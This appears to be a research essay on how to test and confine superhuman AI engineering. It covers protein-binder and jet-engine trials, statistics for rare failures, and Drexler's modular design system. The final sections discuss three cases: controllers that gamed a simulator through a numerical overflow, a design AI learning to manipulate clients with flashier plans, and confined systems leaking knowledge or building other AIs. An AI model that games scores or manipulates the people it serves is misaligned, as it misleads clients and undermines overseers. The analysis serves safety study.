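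This is a large lead over a human design, measured side by side, and few other results in engineering match it. But the comparison favoured Claude in some ways. Claude worked after the competition had ended, and its reading material included reports on the organiser's earlier competitions, so it may have learned from other people's attempts, although it had to check that its designs were original. It also had a 16,000-word prompt from an expert on how to run such a project, and up to 10,000 dollars of computing for a single target. The entrants were whoever chose to compete, and they may have had much less money.

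The results were also uneven. None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein clearly bound to it. The protein has a smooth surface, with little for a binder to hold on to. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, concluded that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. That seems fair for binder design, but as Anthropic points out, a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug.

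### Seven student teams and a jet engine

Proteins are unusually easy to build because a laboratory can order the right sequence and let chemistry or living cells assemble the protein. A jet engine is harder to build because it needs precise machining, parts from many suppliers, and a rotor that spins very fast without touching its housing. In 2026 MIT ran the JARVIS Challenge to test how far AI could speed up this kind of engineering. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* reports that 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. The engine had to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust, run on standard jet fuel and complete five runs of 60 seconds.

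The students had practically unlimited use of Claude, ChatGPT and other leading models, along with professional design software, MIT's workshops and outside manufacturers. Many had never seen the inside of a gas turbine. Teaching staff kept them safe and reviewed their progress every week, but tried not to give away answers. According to a caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), the four weeks were enough for a design and a small test combustor, the part in which the fuel burns. The full engine tests came later, by the end of May.

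One team withdrew in the first week and three reached the final. Two of those tested a complete engine:

| Team | Use of AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast and Fractured | heavy, especially for comparing designs | combustor lit at the first attempt; the engine's rotor rubbed against its housing and seized |
| 811 Crew | reluctant throughout | engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust |

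811 Crew won. MIT AeroAstro gives no figure for the thrust and does not report whether the engine completed the five runs.

AI helped most at the start. It summarised textbooks, taught students to use the design software, found references and compared possible layouts, and one team had an AI agent manage its project. The Fast and Fractured team reached a workable design although none of its members had worked on gas turbines before. From the second week, when the teams moved on to detailed drawings and orders for parts, the models slowed them down by making things up, agreeing too readily with the students and showing little physical understanding. Elizabeth Tupaj of 811 Crew concluded that AI is good at finding and organising information but "can't do design".

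The students also had trouble with suppliers. AI searches found companies that had never dealt with the team and had no interest in its deadline. The companies that delivered were the ones team members already knew personally. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said that manufacturing, more than design or analysis, had determined how fast the project moved.

811 Crew's win is weak evidence against using AI, even though the team was reluctant to use it. The team also knew more about engines, and with only two complete engines nobody can separate the effect of experience from that of AI. Andreea Bobu, one of the organisers, said that the fastest team in the sprint was experienced and relied heavily on AI. The models dated from spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

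More importantly, JARVIS had students use AI rather than setting an AI system against top engineers, so it can't show whether such a system would beat them. It does show that in the spring of 2026, access to the best public models did not make a group of beginners reliable engine builders.

### Whether design is the easy part

Some people expect manufacturing to remain the main obstacle even after AI becomes better than everyone at design. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, Keil (2026) expects superhuman hardware engineers soon but argues that most of their work will still be ahead of them. He writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in manufacturers, so he has a stake in factories being important. When he asked three leading models to help him build an interactive desk lamp, he found that they weren't yet ready to do real hardware engineering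 by themselves.

He argues that information gets lost between the computer and the physical world, in both directions. Even a product made from standard parts depends on having each part in the right place. In 2006 a test of SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket on a Pacific island had to wait for a capacitor, a tiny electrical component, from a shop about 6,000 miles away. Custom parts are harder, because a machinist has to choose the metal, the tools and how to hold the block while cutting it, and two good machinists may choose differently. When a product combines many such parts, their errors add up, as with the ten plates. Many products also need components from outside companies, which have their own schedules.

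Spakovszky's remark about JARVIS supports Keil on what takes the time. But Spakovszky also said that engineering judgement was what separated the teams, and Tupaj complained that the models could not design, so in her experience design was hard for AI as well. Time spent is also a poor guide to difficulty. Choosing the shape of a casting may take an afternoon but require thirty years of experience, and the casting may then take six weeks to arrive, during which nobody has to think about it.

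Keil's division between design and manufacture also seems too sharp. Good engineers design parts that an ordinary workshop can make. The ST5 team gave up branching wires because it could not make them precisely enough, and Dreossi and colleagues' program replaced a filter that broke the fabrication rules. A superhuman engineer might deal with the worn cutter by designing a slot with an adjustable wall, and with the missing capacitor by choosing one that every shop sells. Part of what Keil calls the hard part therefore tests engineering skill.

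Other delays would remain however good the design was. Claude needed one or two days to design its proteins, and Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that making and testing 1,260 of them took just under three weeks. If a round took two days of design and 21 days in the laboratory, a designer that needed no time would shorten it from 23 days to 21, a gain of less than 10 percent. Proteins are also among the quickest things to build.

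These delays limit how much anyone can learn about an engineering system. A software test can run hundreds of tasks several times each in a few days, while a whole season of JARVIS produced two complete engines. Even if a system were far better than any human at designing engines, it could take a year to build enough of them to prove it.

### A fair trial

None of these tests compares an AI system with the best engineers on equal terms. A small water pump would be a good subject for such a trial. The brief might require a certain flow at a certain height, a price below 200 dollars and 500 hours of running without a fault. The winner would be the pump that met all of these requirements and used the least energy. The AI system would compete against a company with a long record of making good pumps, which could use its normal software but not the system under test.

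Both sides would send their drawings to the same workshop in the same format. The workshop would build the two pumps in random order, since machinists often do better the second time. It would send its questions through a go-between, because a machinist who knew which pump came from the AI might take more care with it, or less. Each side would have the same number of chances to change its design after seeing a prototype, because otherwise the trial would partly measure which side gets on better with the workshop.

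The judges should not know who designed which pump. This can be hard to hide, because designs made by machines can look strange. Linden and colleagues said a human expert would be unlikely to produce anything like their antenna. The testers could put each pump in a closed box and show the judges only the measurements. Anthropic did something similar in its test by shuffling the protein sequences before sending them off.

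If both sides have the same budget, the AI system may be able to build more prototypes than the company. Suppose each side has 200,000 dollars and a prototype costs 25,000. The company spends 150,000 on salaries and can afford two prototypes. The AI system uses 10,000 dollars of computing and can afford seven. It might win by trying more designs, even if its designs were worse on average. A client would not mind, because it would still get the better pump. But a trial of design skill should fix the number of prototypes, while a trial of value for money should fix the total budget. Running both would be useful.

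One pair of pumps would prove little, so the testers would need perhaps ten pairs, each with a different brief. If the two sides were equally good and there were no ties, the chance that the AI would win at least nine of the ten is

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024

or about 1.1 percent. Ten of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of results contain exactly nine wins, and one contains ten. Nine wins would therefore be good evidence that the system is better than this company at designing pumps.

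Nine wins in ten pairs would not be good evidence that the system is much better. A system that wins three pairs out of four in the long run would still win nine or more out of ten about 24 percent of the time. A system could also win all ten by a tiny margin, like the bracket that is always one percent lighter. The testers would have to compare the amounts of energy used, and decide before the first build how large a saving would count as vast. They would also have to choose briefs in which a saving that large is possible.

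A pump that fails its 500-hour test should lose to one that passes. If both fail, comparing them shows very little, so the briefs have to be hard enough to separate the two sides but easy enough that at least one usually succeeds. A 500-hour run can catch common faults but not rare ones.

The same trial would be much slower with jet engines. If a workshop needed two months to build and test each pair, ten pairs would take 20 months. If METR's time horizons for software kept growing at their recent rate, they would increase almost fiftyfold in that time, and the result would describe a system that its developer had long since replaced. Two workshops would halve the time, but they would differ in skill, so the same workshop would have to build and test both designs in a pair. A protein trial with ten targets and 30 designs from each side would require 600 designs, fewer than half as many as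 Twist Bioscience tested in three weeks.

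## Judging designs that experts cannot follow or that seldom fail

Measuring can show which of two pumps uses less energy, but the results of many engineering decisions cannot be measured until years later. Until then, assessors can ask the best living engineers, who are good at judging whether a system is as good as they are but much worse at judging whether it is far better.

### The field's best people as judges

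In Alan Turing's test, a judge questions a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, objected that this mostly tests breadth. A machine that matched Einstein at creating physical theories would fail if it handled everyday language badly. Edward Feigenbaum pioneered expert systems, programs built to rival specialists in a single field, and he proposed a version of the test better suited to such programs.

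The organisers would pick three fields of science, engineering or medicine. In each field, a member of the US National Academies would compete with the computer, and another member from the same field would question both without knowing which was which. The judge could set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as one would with a colleague. Everyone could keep to the field's jargon, so the computer would not need full command of English. The computer would pass if at least one of the three judges could not reliably tell it from the human.

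An engineering version could use a structural, a chemical and an electrical engineer. Each judge could make 20 attempts to pick out the computer. A judge who is only guessing gets about ten right, and gets 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time, so 15 would be a reasonable threshold for "reliably". A weak system would make mistakes that no Academy member would make, and the judge would pick it out 20 times out of 20. The judge would also pick out a vastly superior system every time. Feigenbaum recognized that an ultraintelligent computer, in Good's sense, would be "easily discernible" from the human because it would offer solutions and theories that nobody had yet reached.

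Judges could tell the weak system from the superior one by ranking their answers, but only if they can assess those answers. Feigenbaum expected the ultraintelligent computer's theories to be plausible, to hold up when explained, and to be either correct or interesting enough to test by experiment. A judge may find a strange new bridge design interesting enough to test without yet knowing whether it is better than an ordinary bridge.

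The annual Humies awards rely on outside standards instead of an interview. Since 2004 they have given cash prizes for "human-competitive" results from evolutionary computation, the kind of search that produced the ST5 antenna. Under the rules in force since 2026, a result qualifies if it meets at least one of four criteria:

- It would count today as a patentable invention.
- A peer-reviewed journal has published it as a new scientific result, whatever method produced it.
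- It beats the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem that everyone accepts is difficult.
- It wins a regulated competition against people or against programs that people wrote.

The standard has to come from someone other than the entrants, their institutions and their close associates. That would also be a good rule for AI companies' claims about engineering.

All four criteria are pass or fail, so they don't measure how far an entry surpasses human work. A bracket one percent lighter than its predecessor could earn a patent if the change were new and not obvious. One past winner, in pure mathematics, exceeded human performance by several orders of magnitude, but it could have qualified with a far smaller lead. The judges weigh novelty and impact when they choose the winners, but this ranks the entries against each other rather than against people. The awards used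 to have eight criteria. *Analyzing a decade of Human-competitive (“HUMIE”) winners*, by Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, summarises one of them as being equal to accepted scientific results, which an entry could meet by matching human work without exceeding it.

Beating the latest solution to a long-standing problem is the most useful of the current criteria for detecting a vast lead. Many capable people have probably tried to solve such a problem, so the best human solution is less likely to be one that somebody settled for. If the organisers also recorded how much better the new solution was, the criterion would be close to an adequate test of engineering superintelligence.

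### Checking a design that one could not have produced

People can sometimes judge a design without having the skill to produce it. A pump that lifts 2 litres of water a second through 10 metres does about 196 watts of useful work. If it draws 280 watts of electricity to do this, it is 70 percent efficient, and a rival that draws 245 watts is 80 percent efficient. A technician with a bucket, a stopwatch and a power meter can make this comparison without knowing how to shape the blades.

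A proof can be even more convincing than a measurement. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to test. A mathematical proof covers them all, and a small program can check each step even if nobody could have found the proof or designed the circuit. People still have to confirm that the theorem describes what they wanted the circuit to do, but this is much easier than designing it.

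A city's water system is harder to judge than the pump or the circuit, which have clear aims and whose performance depends on little outside them. Suppose an AI system advises a dry city to cancel a planned reservoir, repair its leaking pipes and store winter rain underground. The city's engineers can check parts of this plan, such as the flow through each pipe. But judging the whole plan would take most of the work of producing one, because they would have to estimate rainfall, population and energy prices for the next fifty years, work through the alternatives that the AI rejected, and decide how much a rare shortage matters compared with a higher bill.

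Waiting to see what happens would not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose the reservoir would leave the city short of water in one year out of 50, and the AI's plan in one year out of 200. Shortages would be four times as frequent with the reservoir, yet it would still have about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 years without one. The city can also build only one of the two systems, so it would never see how the other would have done.

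Finding a fault in a design is usually easier than confirming that it is the best one available. An engineer who could never have written the water plan may notice that the underground store lies beneath an old landfill. Experts can therefore catch some mistakes made by a system much more capable than they are. But if they find nothing wrong, the plan may be excellent or it may have faults they cannot detect.

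An AI's explanation can let engineers replace part of such a judgement with a measurement. If the AI argues against the reservoir because a fifth of the water would evaporate, the engineers can measure evaporation from a nearby lake. Many real designs fall somewhere between the pump and the water system, and an AI's lead would be much easier to see if it broke its reasoning into parts that engineers could check.

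### Detectors that scored well before anyone understood them

Computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors show that a design can score highly even when experts understand little of how it works. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and measuring changes in their relative length smaller than the width of a proton. Human experts took decades to develop its layout.

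Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better detector layouts by computer. They used a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, each of which could range from almost fully transparent to almost fully reflective. Making a mirror transparent effectively removes it, so the program could reach very different layouts by adjusting numbers. It tuned up to several hundred of these numbers to make a simulated detector more sensitive, then removed parts that had no effect. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

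The human standard was Voyager, a planned next-generation design for LIGO. It was a high standard because the team first used a computer to optimise more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal. A new layout therefore needed a better arrangement, not just finer tuning, to beat it, and fifty layouts did. For the signals that follow a collision of neutron stars, the best layout was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. A detector that can pick up events 4.1 times as far away covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space, so it might record 69 times as many events.

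This is a vast lead in the simulator. But Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the early outputs were "not comprehensible by people". He said he would have called one of the designs ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. It took months to work out that the program had added a three-kilometre ring in which the light circulates before it reaches the detector. The ring probably exploits a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that LIGO could have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive all along with this idea. That is an enormous gain for such an instrument, but far smaller than the factors in the paper, which apply to selected frequencies on a detector that doesn't exist yet.

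The team also found that it could not rely on the scores alone. When the simulator checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search produced designs with very narrow peaks at those frequencies. The team later found unacceptable thermal noise in the simplified designs. This noise comes from tiny movements in the mirrors' coatings, and the main comparison had left it out. The team reduced it by raising the minimum length of the light paths from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam on each mirror. Even then, the all-purpose design would need better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, the score still omits noise from the mirrors' suspension and from the system that keeps them aligned, and some parts would have to be accurate to about 0.1 percent.

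Understanding a design is therefore useful as a safety check as well as for its own sake. Someone who knows why a layout works can ask which effect left out of the simulation would spoil it. The ring became more credible once physicists traced it to a known theory, because it was then less likely to be a quirk of the simulator.

Software from Mario Krenn's group produced a smaller design, a new way to entangle two particles that had never met, which means putting them into a single shared quantum state. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a Chinese team reported that it had built the experiment successfully. A panel of experts voting on first impressions would probably have marked the design down. Expert judges may well underrate superhuman work because good unfamiliar designs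 can look as odd as bad ones.

Human understanding is also slow. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that it usually takes weeks to understand a computer-designed solution. At three weeks each, one physicist could work through about 17 designs a year, while a fast system might produce that many in a morning. Presenting designs more clearly can speed up understanding. Krenn's group later wrote Theseus, a program that prunes its designs to simple graphs, which people can usually understand at once. In 2026 the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* described a further method that uses language models. But making a design easier to understand can reduce its performance. Krenn and colleagues gave up half of the neutron-star detector's sensitivity to get a simpler version.

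They expect such searches to work wherever there is an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. A city's water system has an enormous number of possible designs, but its simulators are much less reliable than those for laser light, and people disagree about the objective.

### Judging without an answer key

When nobody can tell whether an answer is right, testers can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with one another. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. A structural engineer could use the fact that a beam's minimum safe thickness can't go down when the load increases and nothing else changes. If a system gives a minimum of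 12 centimetres for the lighter load and 10 for the heavier one, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Chess programs are good subjects for this method because they are far better than people. Turning or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling. Leela Chess Zero usually gave the original and altered positions similar values, but in rare cases its estimate of the winning chances changed by as much as 69 percent. In a position from a master-level game, it put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a move. Once Black had made that move, the estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced the number of inconsistencies only by a factor of three to seven. A targeted search for inconsistencies found up to nine times more of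 them than random sampling.

The language models in the study did much worse. GPT-4 estimated the probability that each future event would happen and the probability that it would not. In 11 percent of cases, the sum of the two differed from one by more than 0.2. A special prompt reduced this to 3 percent, but the model then became slightly less consistent when the researchers reworded a question. GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse. Both models are long out of date, but the prompt's side effect is still a useful warning, because a developer could train a system to pass known consistency checks without improving its judgement elsewhere.

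Leela beats every human at chess despite its blunders, so inconsistent answers don't rule out superhuman skill. Consistent answers don't prove it either, since a program that recommends a 10-centimetre beam for every load would pass the thickness check. Consistency checks are best for finding particular answers that nobody should rely on, and they become less useful as a system's errors become rarer.

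Testers could also have rival systems criticise each other's designs. If one system proposed a light footbridge, another might object that the deck would bounce about twice a second, roughly as often as a walker takes a step. An engineer who would never have thought of this problem could check for it in an hour. The judges should count only criticisms that a calculation or test confirms, because false objections can be persuasive.

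Adding people to the exchange would provide a human standard for comparison. If a system finds 30 confirmed faults in specialists' bridges and the specialists find two in the system's bridges, the system has probably designed better bridges and is also the better critic. However, the count would miss faults that neither side can recognise. AI critics trained on the same textbooks may well miss the same faults, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

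Predictions recorded in advance are another form of evidence, because nobody can falsely claim afterwards to have expected the result. Before a workshop builds a new pump, the AI system and a group of engineers could each give a third party sealed estimates of its efficiency, the temperature of its bearings after 100 hours, and which part will fail first. If the engineers' figures were typically 8 percent out and the system's 1 percent, the system would clearly be better at predicting how this kind of pump behaves.

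A system that predicts well might still be a poor designer. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment but doesn't explain its answers. Such an oracle in engineering could pick the best of a thousand designs, but someone else would have to supply them. The questions used to test a system's predictions must also be hard enough, since anyone can predict that a new bridge will survive its first week. Predictions about a city's water supply fifty years from now can't be checked until then. The city could test the system on next summer's evaporation instead, but a system that is excellent at seasonal forecasts might be wrong about population growth.

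### Failures too rare to observe

A safe design seldom fails, so its safety is hard to measure even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Suppose every trial has the same independent chance of failure, p. The probability of getting through n trials without any failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take the highest plausible failure rate to be the one at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

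(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. One failure in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent.

This makes it very difficult to show that a system designs safer structures than people do. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 bridges designed by good human firms have a dangerous flaw. To show by statistics alone that it was better than the firms, an AI system would have to design 15,000 bridges without such a flaw. To show that it was ten times better, it would need 150,000. A run of 300 bridges without such a flaw would prove little, because a system exactly as good as the firms would have about a 94 percent chance of achieving it, and a system five times worse would still have about a 74 percent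 chance.

The numbers are even larger for equipment that has to run for long periods. For critical aircraft systems, engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
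| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, gave the best-known statement of this problem for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single unit that only just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten units running at once, about as many as testers can usually afford, the first failure would still take about 114,000 years on average.

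Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen with each bug removed, and projected the trend forward. Reaching the required reliability would mean removing ever rarer bugs, and finding just the last of these would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking how much confidence a failure-free record should give. If testers start with no useful information about a system and watch it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another t hours is about 50 percent. A year without failures therefore gives about even odds of another, and almost no support for a claim about a hundred thousand years. According to *Software Reliability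 and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate that way.

### Ways around the limit

Large fleets accumulate hours much faster than test units do, but even 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a century to reach 3 billion hours, and passengers would bear the risk in the meantime. The evidence would also be mainly about that aircraft design. Even if the design proved excellent, it would be only one trial of the system that produced it, whose next aircraft may have an unrelated flaw.

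Peter Bishop, a specialist in software safety, questions whether the software has to be so reliable. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, he argues that other safeguards prevent many failures from becoming accidents, and that engineers correct faults once they show up. Suppose a type of aircraft has three dangerous software faults, and each causes one failure before engineers remove it from the whole fleet. If one failure in ten leads to an accident, the faults will cause 0.3 accidents on average. Over 300 million hours of flying, that is one accident per billion hours, although no test could have shown such a rate in advance.

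This is a strong reply for aircraft, because airlines investigate failures thoroughly and can update every plane. It is weaker for a dam, where the first failure may be the disaster. The answer also depends on the number of faults, which nobody knows for a new design. Having 30 faults instead of three would make the accident rate ten times as high.

Accelerated tests use harsher conditions to simulate long use in a short time. A ball bearing's expected life falls roughly with the cube of the load, so 1,000 hours at double the normal load can represent about 8,000 hours of normal use. This works only if the extra load wears out the bearing in the same way as normal use. Engineers know from long experience that it does for ordinary bearings, but they would have to establish this for an unfamiliar design.

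Software that runs rarely can benefit much more from testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program handling one input a day, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 1.3 years of testing to reveal its next fault at the reliability they required. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. They warned that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that testers must also check whether each answer is correct. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all.

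Engineers often try to make failure rarer by using two independent controllers. If each fails once in 100,000 flights and the failures are unrelated, both should fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both controllers, they will fail together about once in 10 million flights, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, even when separate teams write the programs. Two AI systems with similar training would be even less likely than separate teams to produce independent designs.

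For physical structures, a large safety margin is often a better solution than testing many samples. If 20 sample cables break at loads between 95 and 105 kilonewtons, and the bridge never puts more than 30 on a cable, nobody needs to test thousands of cables at 30, because a failure from simple overloading is extremely unlikely. The margin doesn't protect against a cause the engineers overlooked, such as corrosion inside the cable. Software rarely has a comparable margin, because a program can handle 9,999 records correctly and crash on the next one.

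Safety margins also make superhuman designs harder to identify. An AI system might make a bridge 30 percent lighter by finding a better shape, or by removing material that had given the old bridge its safety margin. The lighter bridge might be just as safe if the system predicted the loads more accurately than people do. But the old margin was evidence of safety that an ordinary engineer could check, and without it the engineer would have to trust the system's calculations.

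Formal proof lets assessors judge a design without waiting for it to fail. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computer systems need rigorous mathematical methods, and that these are practical only if engineers design the system to suit them, for instance by limiting how many interacting parts analysts must consider together. A client could require an AI system to follow such rules and supply the proof with the design. The proof might show, for example, that a controller always closes a valve when a sensor reports high pressure, but not that the sensor works or that the valve won't rust.

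Finally, engineers usually have some evidence about a new design before they test it. Suppose they have seen 10,000 failure-free trials of a similar valve and count each as a tenth of a trial of the new one. Adding 300 failure-free trials of the new valve gives the equivalent of 1,300 trials, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 percent to about 0.23 percent. The discount of one tenth is a judgement, and it should be harsher the more the new valve differs from the old one. If each old trial counts for only a hundredth, the limit is 0.75 percent, not much better than the 1 percent from the new trials alone.

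## Whether superhuman engineering could stay confined to engineering

Bostrom's definition allows an engineering superintelligence to be mediocre at everything else, but such a system may not be possible to build. The best engineering might require so much knowledge of people, law and business that a system capable of it would be good at most other things too. This matters for safety because a brilliant aircraft designer is easier to trust if it knows nothing about persuading people or moving money.

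### Drexler's engineering system

Drexler set out a plan for a confined system in the appendix to his 2015 report. The plan starts with his compact learner, which learns extremely well but knows almost nothing. This ignorance is hard to overcome by thinking alone, since even a very clever learner can't work out the vocabulary of a language it has never met. Developers would make many copies of the learner and teach each one a chosen and audited body of knowledge. One copy might learn aerodynamics, another heat flow, and another how structures bend and break. The copies would exchange only things like equations and physical specifications.

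Suppose a freight company wants a hypersonic aircraft to carry urgent cargo across an ocean. The job would go through six steps:

1. A chat program that also understands sketches discusses the request with the company. It knows the users' language and the vocabulary of aircraft, and it produces annotated diagrams and tables of performance targets.
2. A specification generator turns these into a formal, essentially physical description, such as the cargo's mass, the speed, the range and the highest temperature allowed in the hold.
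3. Another program translates in the opposite direction. If no aircraft could meet all the targets from the company's short runway, this program reports the conflict, and the chat program explains it to the company.
4. Design generators propose candidate aircraft, sometimes starting from a catalogue of past solutions.
5. Evaluators score each candidate for drag, strength and skin temperature with the help of a separate simulation server. The generators then try again, until a design meets the specification.
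6. The chat program presents and explains the result. A curator adds the design to the catalogue if it is both new and good.

Each of these parts would be a network of narrower specialists, arranged like the departments of an engineering company. The chat program does no engineering, and the specialists that design the aircraft have no information about the client. Operators reset every specialist before each job, so its inferences about the outside world cannot build up. The catalogue stores designs in a compact, general form, such as a layout of cooling channels that works for many sizes of engine.

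The separation would be imperfect. A specification for breathable air and seats of a certain height reveals something about the passengers. Drexler recognised that some tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and that it can be extremely hard to judge what a clever system might infer from informal knowledge. The catalogue also weakens the fresh start, because it exists to carry information from one job to the next.

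A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would keep the system from learning about people. Developers would train a powerful model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it considers nothing else. A model with no knowledge of how people think should be much less able to deceive them. Human engineers would presumably have to write its specifications, but they could describe people in numbers, such as how far a pilot can reach and how hard a pilot can pull a lever.

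Restricting a model to reasoning about technical problems might not be enough, because the model could still design another AI system that reasons about people. Inspectors would therefore have to examine what the model builds as well as what it reasons about.

### Limiting the task instead of the knowledge

A year after his EA Global talk, Drexler published a book-length report with the same title that relies much less on ignorance. His main example is machine translation. A good translator needs to know about sport, history and human motives, but a translation program only turns one piece of text into another. Drexler expects that many other tasks, perhaps even designing a city's transport system, can combine broad knowledge with a narrow job, though he leaves open how many.

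He admits that an engineering system looks more dangerous than a translator. To be useful, it should model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, and these abilities could let an AI system pursue goals of its own. He proposes giving each ability to a different component and relying on how developers choose components. A wing optimiser is less efficient if it spends computing time on anything except wings, so developers who keep the most efficient optimisers will tend to discard any that do this. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

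That expectation is reasonable when the score measures what the client wants, but less reassuring when cheating raises the score. Aircraft-braking controllers, for example, raised their scores by exploiting a numerical overflow in their simulator.

A system that proposes designs might also learn to manipulate its clients. Suppose it could offer the freight company either of two plans. The better plan is worth 100 million dollars if the company builds it, but the company would accept it only 30 percent of the time. A flashier plan is worth 80 million, and the company would accept it 90 percent of the time. A system trained to maximise the expected result would offer the flashier plan:

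better plan: 0.3 × 100 = 30
flashier plan: 0.9 × 80 = 72

Drexler suggests training the system to maximise the result on the assumption that the client accepts its proposal. It would compare a result of 100 with one of 80, offer the better plan, and gain nothing by overselling. This approach depends on developers wanting such a system. He warns that competition could favour systems whose proposals are merely appealing, as it already does with news stories.

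### The case against confinement

Someone who doubts that superhuman engineering could be confined might argue as follows:

1. The best engineering requires knowledge of users, law, money and organisations.
2. It also requires planning years ahead.
3. This knowledge and planning ability are useful in many other fields.
4. A superhuman engineer would therefore be close to a general intelligence.

The argument's strength depends on how much of the engineering the system does. A narrow solver would receive a finished specification for the hypersonic aircraft and return a design. A whole-project engineer would work on the aircraft from the freight company's first phone call through design, certification, manufacture and repair.

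The narrow solver needs very little knowledge of human affairs. If the law forbids loud sonic booms over land, the specification can include a limit on the pressure wave that reaches the ground. A whole-project engineer has to know about the law, notice that it rules out the most direct route, and decide whether to fly around the coast, make the aircraft quieter or ask the regulator for an exception. It also has to find out who at the freight company can approve the extra cost. This takes a lot of knowledge, but not of unrelated subjects such as poetry or family law.

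The two systems differ even more clearly in long-range planning. The narrow solver may have to predict how the metal will fatigue over thirty years, but it doesn't have to plan its own actions over that time. The whole-project engineer has to order a forging eighteen months before the first test, keep a second supplier in reserve and decide when to give up on a late engine.

People could keep the largest of these decisions. Drexler argues that an AI system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest several excellent options, and that strategic decisions are rarely too urgent for people to choose among them. On a five-year aircraft project, spending four weeks on such choices would add only about 1.5 percent to the schedule. But if people regularly chose worse options than the system would have, keeping the decisions would also reduce quality somewhat.

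It is hard to say where engineering decisions end and strategic ones begin. Drexler conceded in 2015 that means-ends reasoning, which looks for steps that lead to a goal, forms a continuum that "embraces both circuit design and strategic planning". A circuit designer moves a wire to reduce interference, a chip architect drops a feature to meet a deadline, and a director cancels one product to pay for another. All three compare options by their likely consequences, and they differ mainly in what they know about and what they can do. A solver that can only place components and draw wires can't hire a lawyer, however well it plans. Developers can't remove planning from a system and still have an engineer, so to confine it they have to limit its knowledge or its permitted actions.

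The narrow solver's skills might help with turbines and racing cars, which obey the same physics, but hardly with a court case. The whole-project engineer's skills would transfer much more widely, since bargaining with a supplier has a lot in common with bargaining with a trade union. The engineer would still lack much of the specific knowledge other fields require. It might acquire that knowledge within weeks, unless its developers had removed its ability to learn.

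| Claim | Narrow solver | Whole-project engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It needs knowledge of users, law, money and organisations | no, if the specification is good | yes, though not of every field |
| It has to plan years ahead | no | yes, unless people keep the major decisions |
| Its abilities are useful in other fields | mostly where the physics is similar | yes, in many fields |
| It is close to a general intelligence | no | probably close to an AGI, but not necessarily to a general superintelligence |

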